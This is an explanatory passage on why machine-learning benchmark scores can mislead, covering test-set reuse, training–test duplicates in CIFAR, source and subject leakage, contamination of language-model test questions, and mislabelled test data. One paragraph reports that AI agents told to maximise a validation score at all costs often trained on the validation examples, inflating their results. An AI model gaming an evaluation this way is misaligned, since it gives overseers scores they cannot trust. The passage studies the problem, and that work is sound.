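Yadav and Bottou explain the stable rankings by the fact that all the classifiers face the same test images. To compare two classifiers, one can ignore every image on which both are right or both are wrong. Let n₁₂ be the number of images that only the first gets wrong, and n₂₁ the number that only the second gets wrong. The first is worse, with 95% confidence, if

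n₁₂ − n₂₁ ≥ 1.7 × √(n₁₂ + n₂₁)

Suppose the first classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images and the second makes 170. Only the first misclassifies 40 of the images (n₁₂), and only the second misclassifies 10 (n₂₁). The difference of 30 exceeds the threshold of 12, so we can conclude that the second classifier is better. Yadav and Bottou calculate that this conclusion would still hold after a correction for more than 4,500 such comparisons on the same test set. But a correction for just 50 experiments widens the interval around the first classifier's error rate to 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

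The similarity of models probably also reduces the harm from reusing a test set. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues that models in ordinary research agree on most predictions, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than a thousand independent chances of getting a high score by luck. The same effect limits how much choosing among checkpoints inflates a score.

Bertran and colleagues tested a further explanation, that researchers take only a little information from the test set. They had a language model, Claude Opus, train models, check them on validation data and try to improve them. In one version, they told it only whether each model beat the previous best. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh improvement. Using that number as K in Hoeffding's formula, with a small adjustment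 for checking all seven improvements, gives a bound of 4.7 points for 5,000 validation examples. The restricted agent did as well as one that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, its validation scores differed from its scores on untouched data by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

The protection disappeared when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also found large gaps for some automated systems that repeatedly improve themselves against one evaluation set, including a method that keeps the best of several candidates each time. The reassuring results from human researchers may therefore not apply to automated searches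 that make many more comparisons.

### Copies of test images in the training set

Feldman and Zhang found that memorising a training image helps most when the test set contains a near-copy of it. Suppose the image is an odd photograph of a maple tree that the network would misclassify if it hadn't memorised it. If the test set contains the same photograph, slightly cropped, the network will probably give it the memorised label. This counts as a success on new data, but the network may still fail on other odd maple trees. If both copies carry the same wrong label, predicting that label can also count as a success.

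Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, looked for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a trained network's features to find the most similar training image for each test image, and a person then inspected the closest pairs. They counted identical images, differently processed versions of one photograph, and photographs that one can tell apart only at a second glance. For 286 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and 891 of those in CIFAR-100, the training set contained a duplicate. (Recht and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 figure at 8%, so the count depends on how alike two images must be.)

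A 110-layer ResNet made no mistakes on the duplicated CIFAR-10 test images, compared with an error of 5.3% on the whole test set. On CIFAR-100, its error was 2.9% on the duplicates and 26.1% on the whole test set. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source, the network's error rose from 5.26% to 5.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.05% to 29.24% on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the six networks they tested did not change on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 only two nearly equal networks swapped places.

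Most of the 0.51-point rise on CIFAR-10 must come from the replacement images being harder than average. Without the 286 duplicates, the network misclassifies 526 of the remaining 9,714 test images, or 5.4%, so the duplicates had lowered the reported error by only about 0.15 points. The network got roughly one in six of the replacements wrong, close to its 14.8% error on the new CIFAR-10 images of Recht and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the error without the duplicates is 28.3%, so the duplicates had lowered the reported error by about 2.3 points.

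As a rule of thumb, if a share d of the test images have copies in the training set, and the network would otherwise get a share e of those images wrong, memorisation lowers the reported error by up to d × e. Duplicates therefore matter most on hard tasks, where e is large. This may be why *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), whose large image networks are accurate, found that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the results.

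Removing copies from a whole dataset also shrinks the training set, which could itself lower accuracy. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) separated the two effects for networks that classify malicious software from pictures of its code. The networks correctly classified 94.1–100% of test images that had a near-duplicate in the training set. Removing the copies lowered the score, and adding more copies of training images did not restore it, so the drop came from test images losing their copies rather than from the smaller training set.

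The rule also shows why a small effect doesn't prove that a test is sound. If a network gets only 1% of new images wrong, its score would hardly change even if half the test set were copies. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), on brain-tumour scans, recommends scoring the same network on the official test set, on that set without duplicates, and on scans from elsewhere. It warns that people routinely misread a near-zero difference between the first two scores as evidence of a good benchmark.

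### Shared people, sources and exam questions

Training and test sets can overlap even when they have no examples in common. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used archive of time series, describes a task in which a classifier must tell a person's gender from electrical signals in the hand muscles. The same five people appear in both sets. A classifier could score well by recognising each person and recalling their gender, a method that would not work for anyone else. The test score is a fair estimate for new recordings of those five people, but a reader would assume it applies to people in general.

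An article's source can also reveal its label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles on which simple linear classifiers score about 0.99 out of 1. A classifier that used only accompanying information about the articles, not their text, scored 1. Models trained on this collection did little better than chance on a separate set of political statements. In one test with different topics, the validation score peaked at 0.9995 while the test score fell to 0.26, so a validation set from the same source did not reveal the problem.

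Language models have a related problem because their huge collections of training text may include published test questions and answers. *VeRA* (2026) generated new variants of existing problems and compared the accuracy of 16 models on the originals and the variants. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, average accuracy fell by 14.2 points, and every model did worse. The drop was about half as large on the next year's problems, which had circulated for less time, and about one point on a similarly difficult but less widely used set. The variants could have been harder than the originals, but that wouldn't explain why accuracy fell more on problems that had circulated more. The results show how large the effect can be when test items are public, but they are weak evidence about duplicates in image datasets, because these models solve problems rather than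 choose from a fixed list of classes.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular datasets for wrong test labels. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a model's predictions. Five online workers then judged each flagged example (only a sample of them in the largest datasets), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

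| Dataset | Wrong test labels |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation images) | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% |

The average over the ten datasets was 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm didn't flag. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels counted as wrong, the workers agreed on a different single label for about half. For the others, they found that two labels fitted or that neither did, or they couldn't agree.

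Because some CIFAR-10 test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score only 99.46%. The best network in the 2019 replication had an error rate of 1.6% on the original test images, and wrong labels could account for up to a third of that.

Mislabelled test images can also make the worse network score higher. Labelling mistakes tend to follow patterns, such as calling a certain kind of coyote a dog, and a large network can learn these patterns from the training set and repeat them on the test set. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and did worse on the same images once the labels were corrected. Correcting the labels in the existing ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets did not change the networks' rankings. But if the share of mislabelled test images in ImageNet rose by 6%, the smaller ResNet-18 would beat ResNet-50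 on corrected labels. A company that collects its own data cheaply may well have that many errors, and it should correct a sample of its test labels before trusting a small difference in scores.

### What a paper should report

A reader can judge most of these problems only if the paper gives the necessary details:

- The test accuracy of the final checkpoint as well as the best one. In ordinary image classification they may differ by a few tenths of a point, but in adversarial training on CIFAR-10 the difference was about eight.
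- The data that decided each choice, including the number of epochs, the learning rate and the checkpoint. "We chose the learning rate by final test error", as Papyan and colleagues did, is useful information. It tells the reader which way the comparison leans.
- The number of training runs, and whether the score is their average or their maximum.
- The spread between runs with different random seeds. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 points and there is only one run of each schedule, a difference of less than about 0.7 points could easily be luck. With five runs of each, the threshold falls to about 0.3.
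- The result of a search for duplicates between the training and test sets, with the accuracy on the test examples that have no copy. If the data come from people, patients or devices, the paper should also state whether any of them appear in both sets.

Averaging over more seeds reduces the uncertainty from random variation between training runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of test images, which all the runs share. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images, this second uncertainty is a standard error of 0.3 points, and it stays almost the same however many networks someone trains. A claim about the accuracy itself therefore needs a margin for each source. A claim that one schedule beats another should rest on an image-by-image comparison, which cancels much of the error from the choice of test images.
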